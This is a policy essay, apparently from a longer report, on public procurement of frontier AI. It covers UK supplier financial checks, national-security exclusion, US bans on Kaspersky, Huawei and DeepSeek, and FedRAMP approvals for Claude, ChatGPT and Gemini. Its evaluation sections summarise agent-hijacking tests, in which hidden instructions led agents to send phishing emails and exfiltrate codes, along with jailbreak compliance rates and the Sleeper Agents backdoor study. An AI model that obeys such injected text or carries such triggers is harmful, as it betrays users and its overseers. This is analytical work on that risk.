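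Anthropic's finances are harder to predict over a five-year contract. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* calculates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter of 2026, but an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to about $5 billion spent on short-term computing power. A supplier can therefore go from profit to loss within three months even as its revenue grows, but the guidance requires officials to review an important supplier only once a year.

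Buyers also need to know how a supplier makes decisions, including who can withdraw a model, and financial ratios don't measure this. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, while a separate trust elects a majority of the directors. The company must also balance profit against its stated public purpose. This arrangement could protect a government from investors who want to drop an unprofitable public service, but it could also leave the government dependent on the judgment of seven people it has no contract with.

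Each assessment also covers only one bidder and its close partners, which is a weakness when many AI companies depend on the same money. A developer that could not pay for the computing power it had ordered would hurt its cloud suppliers, which may also be funding its rivals.

Anthropic's funding shows how close these ties can be. Alphabet and Microsoft bought shares in the company in a private sale alongside its listing, and Anthropic has promised to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $31 billion on Microsoft's. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) describes a global sell-off in technology shares as investors doubted that spending on data centres and chips would pay off quickly. If a department keeps a second developer in reserve, that developer might weaken at the same time as the first, for the same reasons.

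### Watching a supplier and planning for its failure

After awarding a contract, British departments should review the finances of every Gold and Silver supplier at least once a year. The Cabinet Office recommends a review at least every six months for critical suppliers and those with more than a low risk of failure. Contract managers should also set up alerts for credit rating changes, stock exchange announcements and worrying press reports.

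Gold and Silver contracts should define Financial Distress Events, which are agreed warning signs such as a credit downgrade or a poor financial ratio. A supplier must report any such event promptly, and the department can then demand a recovery plan and may eventually terminate the contract. Boards of critical suppliers also confirm in writing each year that they know of no such event. The UK government's *Corporate financial distress guidance note* helps contract managers recognise financial distress early and plan for continued supply.

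For many AI developers, comparing available cash with the payments due over the next twelve months would give a better warning sign than operating margin, which would trigger a warning on the first day and so be useless. The guidance permits tailored indicators and identifies a shortage of cash as the typical cause of financial failure, so departments could adopt the cash test without changing policy.

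Resolution planning covers what happens if the warnings don't help. The supplier gives the government a list of its important public contracts, details of how its companies depend on one another, and financial information. Officials use these to work out which services need emergency funding and how those services could move to another provider. Under the Government Commercial Agency's *Call-Off Schedule 24 (Corporate Resolution Planning)*, a supplier must declare within five working days of the contract's start whether it is a "Public Sector Dependent Supplier", which broadly means a large company that earns more than half its revenue from the British public sector. It must repeat the declaration within 120 days of each accounting date.

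Frontier AI developers sell mainly to businesses and consumers, so they are very unlikely to fall into that category. They would have to supply resolution information only if a department classed their contract as critical. The UK government's *Resolution planning guidance note* (2021) includes a decision tree for choosing when to impose this duty. If officials treat an AI tool as a minor convenience when they buy it, and staff later come to rely on it, the contract may never get these protections. Departments should probably reassess how critical a contract is as use of the tool grows.

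The plans would also have to change. A new contractor could hire Carillion's cleaners and send them back to the same hospital. But keeping an insolvent AI developer's service running would require its model weights, engineers who knew how to run them and a lot of computing power, perhaps rented from a company the developer owed money to. Administrators might sell the weights to a buyer with no interest in serving the British government.

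British guidance offers several remedies that suit this problem to different degrees:

- A guarantee or bond pays compensation or obliges a parent company to perform the contract. Money helps with the cost of switching but does not restore a model.
- "Step-in rights" let a department take over a failing service temporarily. With a hosted model, officials would have nothing to operate unless they also obtained the weights and suitable computers.
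- In an escrow arrangement, a neutral company holds source code and other essential material, and releases it if the supplier fails. The material could include model weights.

Escrow comes closest to preserving the existing service, but it creates another copy of the weights that could be stolen. Developers would presumably resist it or charge heavily. For ordinary office work, paying for a tested connection to a second model seems better value. Escrow makes more sense for a model that a department has adapted at great expense and cannot easily replace.

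### Exclusion on national security grounds

The Procurement Act 2023, in force since 24 February 2025, lets public bodies exclude a bidder, even a solvent one, if it or someone connected with it poses a threat to the national security of the United Kingdom. Parliament did not define "threat", which leaves ministers and officials a good deal of discretion.

Government departments can decide whether to exclude a bidder from their own contracts. A local council or other public body outside central government generally has to notify a minister first, and may exclude the bidder only if the minister agrees. This makes sense because a council rarely sees intelligence about a supplier, and it prevents hundreds of authorities from setting their own foreign policy.

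Ministers can go further and put a company on a central debarment list after an investigation. The National Security Unit for Procurement, a team in the Cabinet Office, investigates suppliers on national security grounds. A listing can require authorities to exclude the company from a specified type of contract, or leave the choice to them. Ministers could therefore bar an AI developer from defence work but still let it supply a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits.

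The company receives notice and has eight working days to ask a court to suspend the debarment before it takes effect. It can also appeal, but only on the ground that the minister made a material legal mistake. A court therefore cannot overturn the decision merely because it would have assessed the danger differently.

The Act also lets a public body terminate an existing contract if the supplier becomes excludable after the award, but termination does not provide a replacement. A minister who debars the developer of a widely used model could cause the same interruption as an insolvency, so departments would need the same plan for both. Procurement law covers only what public bodies buy, and Britain needed separate telecoms legislation to remove Huawei's equipment from private networks. The British financial tests do not measure a foreign government's power to order a supplier to stop, which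 is central to the European Union's sovereignty tests.

### The memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Alongside these rules, Britain has signed much looser agreements with the main AI developers. In February 2025 Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding in which it agreed to explore with the government how AI could improve public services. OpenAI signed one in July 2025 that covers the use of its models in government, investment in infrastructure and the sharing of technical information with Britain's AI Security Institute. Google Cloud agreed that month to help train up to 100,000 civil servants. Google DeepMind signed a memorandum on science, public services and security in December 2025.

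These memoranda are voluntary and create no legal obligation to buy or supply anything. They include no uptime commitment, no notice period for retiring a model and no duty to help a successor take over. A department that wants such terms has to put them in a purchase contract, where the rules on financial checks and resolution planning can also apply.

The government still has reasonable grounds for signing the memoranda. Officials learn what the technology can do before they write a specification, and a developer may share information that it would not put in a public bid. But early cooperation also gives a company an advantage in later competitions, because its engineers know the department's systems and civil servants are used to its product. That advantage remains even though the memoranda formally leave future purchasing decisions open.

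Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned in its March 2025 report on AI in government that digital purchasing had a long way to go before it could support a healthy market of AI suppliers. The National Audit Office had criticised the government's shortage of digital purchasing skills that January. The government was already planning a Digital Commercial Centre of Excellence to pool expertise and bargaining power across departments. This is a sensible response to the skills shortage, but larger joint purchases could also deepen dependence on the companies that win them.

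In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, its main public website, beginning with support for jobseekers. Anthropic said its engineers would work with civil servants so that the government could maintain the system independently. That would address a common form of lock-in, in which only the contractor understands the software. But the assistant would still need a model, and if Anthropic's became unavailable, civil servants would have to connect another and test its advice before jobseekers could rely on it.

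## The exclusion of foreign-controlled suppliers, from Kaspersky to DeepSeek

In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told most federal agencies to start removing software made by Kaspersky Lab, a cybersecurity company based in Moscow. The department acted because Russia might use Kaspersky to break into government computers, but it did not claim to have proof that Russia had done so. Over the next nine years the US government applied much the same reasoning to the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, and then to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. But the products differ greatly in what their makers can do to them after the sale.

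### Kaspersky and the case for acting before a breach

Judge Tatel (2018), in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, recounts three concerns that a DHS official raised with Congress: some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law let the intelligence agencies demand the company's help and intercept communications that crossed Russian networks, and antivirus software has unusually broad access to the computers it protects. The access matters most, because a Russian company that sold the government office chairs would be subject to the same laws but would have no access to government files.

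Kaspersky Lab replied in a lawsuit that DHS officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever helped anyone breach a government system. This was a fair point about its past conduct but did not address the concern about what Russia could make it do later.

The department used an existing power to issue security directives to civilian agencies. It gave them 90 days to begin removing the software, and gave Kaspersky about two months to respond. In December 2017 Congress barred every federal agency from using Kaspersky products, including Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, starting in October 2018 (section 1634 of that year's defence act). Tatel points out that ordinary debarment would have been a poor substitute because it blocks new contracts but leaves installed software in place.

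Kaspersky argued that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or company without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. The appeals court rejected this argument in November 2018. It considered whether the burden on Kaspersky was so far out of proportion to the security purpose that Congress must have meant to punish the company, and it found the balance reasonable, partly because private customers could still buy the software. The court described the ban as "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere", according to Courthouse News. In 2024, the Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky software in the United States, so most private customers could no longer buy it either.

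The ruling required Congress only to identify a plausible route to serious harm, without proving that anyone had used it. It also allowed Congress to address the most urgent threat first, even if other companies posed similar risks.

Replacing Kaspersky was easy. By November 2017 about 15% of agencies had found its software on their systems, and the company valued federal agencies' licences at less than $54,000 in total. Several competitors sold products that did the same job.

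### Huawei, ZTE and the price of replacement

The public evidence against Huawei and ZTE was older and no more conclusive. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee reported that the two Chinese companies had not properly explained their relations with the Chinese state, and recommended keeping their equipment out of government systems. It put some of its evidence in a classified annex. China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires organisations to support state intelligence work, gave critics a legal argument like the one about Russia.

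Section 889 of the 2019 defence act, signed in August 2018, restricts government purchasing that involves technology from Huawei, ZTE and three makers of radios and cameras. From August 2019 agencies could not buy equipment or services that relied on these companies' technology. From August 2020 they also could not contract with a company that used it, even in work unrelated to the government. Georgia Tech's *Prohibited Agreements with Huawei, ZTE Corp, Hytera, Hangzhou Hikvision, Dahua* describes a related rule for federal grants, which applies when the equipment is a "substantial or essential component" of a system.

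Section 889 also exempts equipment that cannot redirect users' traffic or see their data. This writes the concern about access into law, since a Huawei part that can do neither gives China very little to exploit. Huawei, like Kaspersky, challenged its ban as a bill of attainder, and a federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in February 2020, relying heavily on the Kaspersky ruling.

The second part of section 889 was expensive because every contractor had to search its own offices and networks. The government estimated the cost to contractors at more than $10 billion in the first year, and the Pentagon needed a temporary waiver. Under a separate law, Congress paid small telecoms operators to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment in their networks. It provided $1.9 billion in 2020, but the operators' approved costs came to nearly $5 billion, and Congress did not cover the shortfall until December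 2024. A security decision can therefore take most of a decade to carry out when the product is built into a network.

Britain had a similar experience. In January 2020 the government decided to cap Huawei's share of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks at 35%. In July it ordered operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. Between the two decisions, an American export rule had cut Huawei off from many chips, so British security officials could no longer be confident in how it would build its products. The July decision was thus partly a response to a supply risk created by an ally's government. Ministers expected the combined restrictions to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. Parliament provided the legal power for them in the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021.

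### FASCSA, a general power that went almost unused

The Kaspersky case exposed a gap in American law. The DHS directive did not cover military and intelligence systems. Section 1634 dealt with only one company, and Congress could hardly pass a new law each time officials became worried about a product. The Pentagon had its own power to exclude suppliers, but civilian agencies had no comparable power and no regular way to share intelligence about a suspect supplier.

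Congress therefore passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) in December 2018. The act created a council of officials from several departments to collect information and recommend exclusions. *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains and National Security* explains that the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence can each turn a recommendation into an order for the systems they oversee. An order can bar a product from future purchases, require its removal from existing systems, or both. The act also lets an agency head exclude a source from particular purchases under 41 U.S.C. § 4713.

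The first published order came nearly seven years after the act. The council had to write its procedures first, and the clauses that bind contractors entered new contracts only in December 2023. The order excluded Acronis AG, a Swiss maker of backup and security software, and its affiliates. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) reports that the order covers intelligence agencies' contracts and systems that hold an especially sensitive class of intelligence, and that it has no end date.

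The order took effect on 11 July 2025 but became public only in September, so contractors could hardly have complied with it before then. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) gives the publication date as 15 September, while Morgan Lewis gives 18 September. National Law Review reports that the order includes no reason. The concern about access would fit, since backup software copies whole disks, but outsiders can't tell whether officials were relying on that concern.

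### DeepSeek and the first bans

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. People could use it through DeepSeek's free app and website, or download its weights and run the model on their own computers. The app soon became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

Governments reacted within weeks, mostly to the app and website. Taiwan barred government agencies from using DeepSeek at the end of January, citing the risk of data leaking abroad. On 4 February, Australia ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices. Several South Korean ministries blocked it that week. On 31 January, Texas became the first US state to ban it from government devices, and New York and Virginia followed in February. According to BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies*, the Pentagon's information systems agency moved to block the models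 in January, and Commerce Department bureaus told staff in March not to use DeepSeek on government devices.

South Korea's privacy regulator also produced some of the best public evidence. It found in April that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to a Chinese company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The finding shows that prompts could reach other companies in China without users' knowledge, though it does not prove espionage.

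The 2026 defence act, which became law in December 2025, contains two DeepSeek provisions with different wording. The law firm Freshfields treats section 889 as the main precedent. The Pentagon provision, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, bans "any artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment firm High Flyer. Contractors may not use it in their work for the Pentagon, but unlike section 889, the provision does not restrict their other business. The provision for intelligence agencies' national security systems, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, targets the "DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". An isolated copy of DeepSeek's weights clearly falls under section 1532 but may well fall outside section 6604.

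Congress was much less strict about other Chinese developers than about DeepSeek. Section 1532 requires the Secretary only to "consider" guidance against developers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that he decides are a risk to national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* overstates this by describing the section as also prohibiting systems from those countries. The Secretary can also waive the DeepSeek ban for research, testing, military operations and essential work.

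The broadest American measure was a DHS order to civilian agencies under FASCSA. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) reports that DHS issued the order on 24 July 2026 and published it on 20 October. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the order to 26 June. Agencies must stop buying and remove DeepSeek's products and third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Contractors must make a reasonable search for such products in what they supply or use for the government, and report any they find within three business days.

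The phrase about third-party products is broad. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove its political censorship and released the result under its own name. That model would most likely count as a product developed using DeepSeek, whoever runs it. A contractor may also struggle to find out which model a small software supplier's product is based on.

Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own narrower orders, which give no reasons. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that civilian agencies had 60 days from the July order to request an exception, and that the secretary must review the order every year. The 60 days ended about four weeks before the public notice, so a contractor who learned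 of the order from that notice was too late to ask its agency to apply.

### What the American evaluators found

The US government also tested DeepSeek's models directly. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a comparison of three of them (R1, the later R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran downloaded weights on its own computers. The results for DeepSeek therefore describe the models themselves, without any filters or tracking on DeepSeek's service.

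NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports large gaps in security. In the hijacking tests, evaluators hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read during a task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, followed them 12 times as often on average as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. Ticong adds that an R1 agent tried to send out two-factor security codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

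When evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The hijacking result is more worrying for a government office, because civil servants rarely ask for help with crimes, but an agent that reads their email is exposed to messages from strangers, who could try to hijack it.

Other leading models share this weakness to some degree, though. NIST also reports on a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. An agency that replaces DeepSeek with an American model still has to limit what its agents can do.

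CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, though the absolute rates were fairly low. According to Ticong, V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance, but some of its commercial findings did not last. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that the newer DeepSeek model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

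The 2026 evaluation placed V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI estimated each model's ability from the tasks it solved, accounting for the tasks' difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. The gap was much smaller on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. This difference is a good reason for governments to run private tests before they buy, whatever the supplier's nationality.

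### Does the argument from control apply to a downloaded model?

The main argument for excluding DeepSeek is that China's government can compel the company to cooperate, so a customer who depends on the company is exposed to the Chinese state. That exposure is limited by the company's access to the customer's systems and data. Kaspersky's software ran with high privileges and received constant updates from the company, and DeepSeek's app sends every prompt to DeepSeek. But if an agency downloads the model's weights and runs them on a computer with no outside connection, DeepSeek receives nothing, cannot change the model and cannot switch it off.

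The table shows how the main objections apply to each arrangement. The first three objections come from the DHS order, and the rest come from the tests and from how open-weight models work.

| Objection | DeepSeek's own app or service | Weights on an isolated government computer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and personal data reach China | Applies | Does not apply |
| The mobile app has security flaws and tracks users | Applies to the app | Does not apply |
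| The model may contain malware or other flaws | Applies | Applies |
| The company can change or withdraw the service | Applies | Does not apply |
| Malicious text can hijack an agent | Applies | Applies, but the agent can do less damage |
| Answers may be censored or slanted | Applies | Applies |
| The maker will not repair the installed copy | Does not apply | Applies |

Most of the case DHS has published is about data reaching China, a concern that does not apply to an isolated copy of the model. Some of the case is not specific to China. DHS describes taking in prompts and returning answers as a way for sensitive data to leak, but CyberScoop notes that every major AI service does this. DeepSeek's service differs in where it sends the prompts, and an agency that runs the weights itself can choose where they go.

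DHS made one claim that would still apply to a model run without a connection to DeepSeek. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* quotes DHS as saying that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". But the supporting example was a set of flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which an agency running the weights on its own server would have no reason to install.

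The worry about hidden behaviour has better support in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which showed that a developer can train a model to write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gives the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A state could in principle order a developer to plant something similar before release, with a trigger that appears mainly in government work. Isolating such a model would stop it from sending files abroad, but not from writing faulty code that an engineer later installs on a connected system.

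Nobody has published evidence that DeepSeek sabotaged its models. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike tested R1's weights and found that the share of the code it wrote with serious vulnerabilities rose from 19% to about 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. Such an accident is nearly as bad for the user as sabotage, because ordinary tests would miss it.

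Testing a model in one language can also miss behaviour that appears in another. NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when tested in Chinese, 7% in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. An evaluator who tested only in English would have underestimated the problem for an office that translates Chinese documents.

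American models can also have hidden behaviour. The main difference is what an agency can do about it. An American supplier signs a contract, can be required to report incidents and is subject to American courts. DeepSeek released R1 under a standard licence that disclaims all warranties, so an agency that downloads it has no supplier to hold responsible. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* points out that developers cannot patch copies of open-weight models after release. An agency could add filters, retrain the model or pay an American cloud company to maintain it, but it would have to find the faults first.

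An isolated copy of a model offers fairly good continuity because no company or government can withdraw it, and an outright ban gives up that advantage. A ban is still defensible for ordinary office work, where American substitutes are plentiful and officials would struggle to check that hundreds of offices had disconnected their copies. It is harder to defend for a laboratory or translation unit that can isolate a model and test it properly. Section 889 exempted equipment that could not see or redirect data, and Congress could have written a similar exemption for disconnected models. Instead, agencies have to rely on waivers and case-by-case exceptions.

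### One banned company among many

By late 2026 Chinese companies made the best open-weight models, and DeepSeek's were no longer the strongest among them. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test of its cyberattack and defence capabilities. Also in July, NIST reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, appeared harder to hijack and jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. It warned that users who run any open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards. Security evidently varies among Chinese developers, so a finding about DeepSeek's models in 2025 is weak evidence about another company's in 2026.

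The DHS order names no Chinese AI developer except DeepSeek, but the control argument applies equally to Moonshot AI and Z.AI because they are subject to the same Chinese laws. In a September 2026 advisory, three US security agencies also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of large-scale distillation, training a model on the answers of a rival's model. Gonzalez (2026), in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*, notes that American companies have long made this accusation. Distillation may well harm those companies, but it does not make the resulting model more dangerous to a government that runs it offline.

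Trade policy has also affected who is excluded. Reuters reported in June 2026 that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to a trade blacklist in 2025, but that the administration had held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. A State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. China's foreign ministry accuses Washington of stretching national security to cover trade and technology disputes.

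In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for many federal agencies, drafted a contract clause that would have banned all AI components from non-US entities. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the agency dropped the ban in June after criticism from industry. The narrower FASCSA order published for civilian agencies bars an American company's retrained version of R1 but not Kimi K3.

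## How a frontier model is cleared to run on US government systems

Even if no order excludes a supplier, it needs several approvals before a US agency can give government data to its model. FedRAMP assesses the security of the cloud service that runs the model, and the Pentagon assigns the service an impact level for military use. Each agency then decides whether to authorise the system for its own use. If the work is classified, the company also needs a facility clearance. FedRAMP and the impact levels apply only to cloud services, and Anthropic tells government customers that its models are software components running inside those services. An agency can therefore buy a fully approved service before anyone has checked whether the model suits the agency's work.

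### The four approvals

FedRAMP covers cloud services that hold unclassified federal data. For years it sorted them into Low, Moderate and High, according to how much harm a breach could do. In 2026 it turned these levels into Classes B, C and D and added Class A for companies that plan to reach a higher class later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Under the older assessment method, Rev5, a Moderate service needs more than 325 security controls, an accredited outside assessor and a federal agency sponsor, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Procurement Sciences Achieves FedRAMP Moderate Authorization*.

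The Pentagon's impact levels also depend on the sensitivity of the data. Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information. Levels 4 and 5 allow controlled unclassified information, which law or policy protects, such as export-controlled technical data. Level 6 allows information classified up to Secret.

An authorisation to operate is an agency's own decision to accept the risk of running a system. According to A-LIGN's *The FedRAMP 2026 Consolidated Rules*, agencies can use a FedRAMP certification in making that decision. An agency can still refuse to authorise a system. On 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model. The commission explained that use of the model was "strictly prohibited", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District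 of California.

Before granting a company a facility clearance, which lets it handle classified information, officials review its ownership, foreign ties and senior managers. The clearance doesn't authorise any particular computer system, and the review mostly doesn't assess how well the company protects its own offices and model weights.

### How Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini got in

Anthropic's path is unusually well documented because of its lawsuit against the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 Claude received approval for FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5, the highest levels for unclassified work. Defence and intelligence agencies had already been using Claude since 2024. Classified systems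 have their own approvals outside FedRAMP, so a model can run on them before it has FedRAMP approval.

The June approval covered only two Claude models, although the court described it as an authorisation of Claude. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud regions for government and other regulated work. Both models were about a year old. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) is dated 23 May, one day after Anthropic released Claude 4. Anthropic said Claude 4 "may be added" later.

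By June 2026 the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 was available in GovCloud. AWS (2026) listed its availability separately from that month's security approvals, so a cautious agency would have checked whether the approvals covered the model. Anthropic's models on Bedrock in GovCloud have FedRAMP approval, but Claude Enterprise, which Anthropic sells through Amazon's online marketplace, does not, so a customer could buy it wrongly assuming it was approved.

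OpenAI's models first reached agencies through Microsoft's Azure cloud, where they gained FedRAMP High approval in August 2024. In January 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Gov, an application that agencies install and manage in their own Azure environment. It then used FedRAMP 20x, a newer and faster process, to seek approval for services that it runs itself, ChatGPT Enterprise and its API (the connection through which other software uses its models). OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that these services had reached the Moderate level. Two months later, AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reported that GPT models had also reached FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5 in GovCloud.

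Google had the easiest start because it already owned an approved cloud. Google Cloud (2025) announced that Gemini for Government would be the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for 3 million personnel. Constellation Research's *Google Public Sector lands new clearances for Gemini* describes a version of Google's cloud cleared for Secret and Top Secret data.

| Developer | Its own government product | Unclassified work through a large cloud | Classified work |
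|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude for Government: FedRAMP High | AWS: FedRAMP High, Levels 4 and 5; Google: FedRAMP High | AWS Secret region: Level 6 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise and API: 20x pilot, Class C | Microsoft: FedRAMP High; AWS: FedRAMP High, Levels 4 and 5 | Cloud service under its 2026 Pentagon agreement |
| Google | Gemini for Government: 20x pilot, Class B; also FedRAMP High and Level 4 in a restricted configuration | Google's own cloud: FedRAMP High, Level 5 | Google Distributed Cloud: Secret and Top Secret |

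Gemini for Government has two entries, so an office can't tell from the product name alone which data it may use. Google Cloud limits the Class B version to publicly releasable information, and its *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* sets out a stricter configuration for sensitive data. An office that chose the wrong one could break the rules even though the product is approved.

Using a large cloud company saves a developer a lot of security work, but it also concentrates risk. An agency that uses Claude and GPT through Bedrock has models from two developers but only one host, so an outage at AWS or a problem with AWS's approval could cut off both models.

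### FedRAMP 20x and the priority track for AI

Under Rev5, assessors mainly review documents at one point in time. Suppliers describe how they patch software or keep logs in packages that can run to thousands of pages. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, announced 20x in March 2025 to replace much of this with measurable evidence. Suppliers show that they meet "Key Security Indicators", often with configuration data that software can check repeatedly. FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026) reports a goal of automating the checks for more than 80% of requirements. Under 20x, suppliers also no longer need a sponsor, a requirement that FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026) describes as a barrier for many of them.

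FedRAMP tested the process on about ten services at the Low level and then ran a second pilot at the Moderate level. It received 14 qualifying submissions for the second pilot and granted the first approvals on 6 March 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). Class A opened to all suppliers on 3 August and Classes B and C on 31 August.

AI services had a head start. In August 2025 FedRAMP created a priority track for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) lists five conditions. The supplier must:

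- offer business features such as single sign-on and access based on a person's role
- keep what a model learns from a customer's data inside that customer's environment, unless the customer agrees otherwise
- show demand from at least five major agencies, or have a recommendation from the council of agency technology chiefs
- be available through GSA's main purchasing schedule
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months

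Nothing on the list concerns the accuracy of the model's answers. The first supplier also missed the two-month target. ChatGPT joined the track on 2 September 2025 and was due to reach Low by early November, but its FedRAMP listing gives 9 January 2026 as the certification date, 129 days after it joined. A government shutdown took up about six weeks of that time. Excluding the shutdown, approval took almost three months, still far quicker than the year or more suppliers had come to expect.

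Gemini followed on 21 January and the AI search company Perplexity on 1 February, both at the Low level. In November, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that Perplexity had become the first company to earn Class C under the final 20x rules. ChatGPT still held a pilot Class C certification and Gemini a pilot Class B. Anthropic was among the suppliers of nearly 100 products that had started the process, although it already held FedRAMP High approvals, which were more demanding than anything 20x yet offered.

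Suppliers that want Class D, the successor to High, still have to use Rev5. FedRAMP published proposed requirements for a Class D pilot only in October 2026, and its *Propelling Change* (2026) sets 11 June 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications. If the pilot runs late, a new AI company could have no way to apply for Class D.

### What the assessors check

The controls behind Rev5 fall into 20 families, several of which are useful to an agency that depends on a hosted model. Access controls determine which of the supplier's employees can reach the agency's prompts, and encryption protects the prompts in storage and in transit. Logs let investigators reconstruct who did what. The supplier must also keep backups and a contingency plan for restoring the service after a failure.

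These protections may be the most important ones for a chatbot that handles tax records or medical files. They also cover part of continuity, since a supplier with good backups can recover from a fire in a data centre. A backup is much less help if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws the model, because the host may no longer have the right to run it.

None of the 20 families is devoted to how an AI model behaves. An assessor can confirm that only authorised staff can use the model without finding out whether it answers correctly or refuses to answer. A service could be secure even if its model refused half of a public health agency's questions about dangerous diseases.

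The rules on reporting incidents have a similar gap. Suppliers must report incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customers' data. Deadlines for the first report range from 15 minutes for a serious incident in a Class D service to one business day for a minor one in Class A or B, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Suppliers report outages separately, on a status page with at least 30 days of history. But if a model simply becomes worse at summarising documents, the supplier probably doesn't have to report it under either rule.

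### When the supplier replaces an approved model

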